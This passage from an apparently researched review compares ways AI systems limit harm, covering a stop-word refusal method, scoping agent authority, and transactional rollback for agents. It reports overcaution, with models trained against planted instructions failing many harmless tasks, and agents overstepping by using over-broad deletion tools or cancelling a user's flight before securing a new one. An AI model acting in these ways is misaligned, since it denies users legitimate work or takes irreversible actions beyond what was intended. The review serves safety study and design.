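| Average of all seven | 71.2% | 55.0% | 8.0% |

Only output with the highest harm score, 5 out of 5, counted as unsafe, so the true rates of harmful output are probably higher.

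The method ends in a hard refusal, although Pan and colleagues call it redirection because it gives the model a different task, which is to stop. The user gets one word and an unfinished file, with no explanation or alternative.

Permission to fail mattered in all three models that Pan and colleagues examined more closely. Without it, unsafe output rose from 4.0% to 49.3% in Grok and from 3.0% to 19.3% in Kimi K2.5. Removing the fixed word "Refused." raised Grok's rate to 81.7% but made no difference for Kimi. A developer would therefore have to test the instruction on each model.

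Pan and colleagues report no tests on harmless tasks, a serious gap because the instruction also covers "anomalous" test data. Read literally, it could stop a model from inventing odd temperature readings to test a faulty thermostat. A more useful reply would finish the safe parts of the code and recommend an established dataset for the rest. However, Grok's result suggests that anything less rigid than a fixed stop could fail in some models.

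### Limiting what an agent does

An agent can cause harm through its actions even if everything it writes is harmless. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is too coarse for this problem because it accepts or rejects a whole action. They would limit the action's scope instead. If A is the authority that the user has granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, then the action is within bounds when

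auth(a) ⊆ A

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old drafts from one folder, and the agent chooses a tool that can delete anything in the account. Refusing would leave the drafts in place, while a tool restricted to that folder would delete them safely. Li and Zhao want a separate check outside the model to allow each action, narrow it or pass it to a person. Narrowing an action is much like a safe completion, except that it limits access instead of content.

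In earlier tests, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Training agents to be suspicious can clearly make them worse at harmless tasks. Li and Zhao go further and claim that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. That seems too strong, because in their own opening example, a model without the extra training refuses a planted instruction to delete an account without any outside check.

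Limiting an agent's scope also doesn't prevent harm when a user grants all the authority needed for a harmful purpose, so the agent still has to refuse that user.

Another objection is that partly completing an action can be worse than not starting it. Part of an answer is often useful, but the steps of an action may depend on each other. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book a later one. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported that they couldn't rebook. They stayed within the authority the user had granted, but left the user with no flight.

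Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and hold back from the other, for example because of a missing detail or a failed tool. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Most of these tasks were not malicious, so the problem is broader than safety refusals.

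One remedy is to treat linked steps as a single transaction. *Cordon* (2026) holds back effects on the outside world until it has validated the whole set, and discards recoverable changes if validation fails. *Atomix* (2026) likewise delays irreversible effects. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adds the option of compensating for a step the software can't reverse. In the flight example, the agent would secure the new seat before cancelling the old one.

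Such protection still seems uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents and found that only 27 included a way to roll back changes. Backtracking deletes text from the conversation, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this does not undo a change to a file or a message already sent. It also cites evidence that holding external actions until they are validated reduced irreversible mistakes.

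### Matching the response to the situation

| Situation | Suitable response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate request uses alarming words | Answer in full | Campbell and colleagues show the cost of refusing; verifying the user's role for sensitive details is a judgement |
| A dual-use request carries limited potential for harm | Give a safe completion and say that it leaves something out | Zheng and colleagues for the benefit to users; disclosing the omission is a judgement |
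| A leaked detail could contribute to a catastrophe | Refuse the detail and help with safe parts of the subject | Judgement, based on the decision rule |
| The user declares a plan to hurt someone | Refuse courteously | OpenAI's policy; judgement |
| The user is in distress | State the limit once, stay in the conversation and suggest help that suits the person | Tang and colleagues, from a small study; Deng and colleagues, from simulated users |
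| A task requires harmful filler data | Stop and leave the fields empty | Pan and colleagues; effect on harmless tasks unknown |
| An agent has more access than the task needs | Complete the task with narrower access | Li and Zhao, mainly an argument |
| An agent's steps depend on each other and some are irreversible | Check every step first, then carry out all of them or none | Liu and colleagues for the problem; *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for holding actions back |
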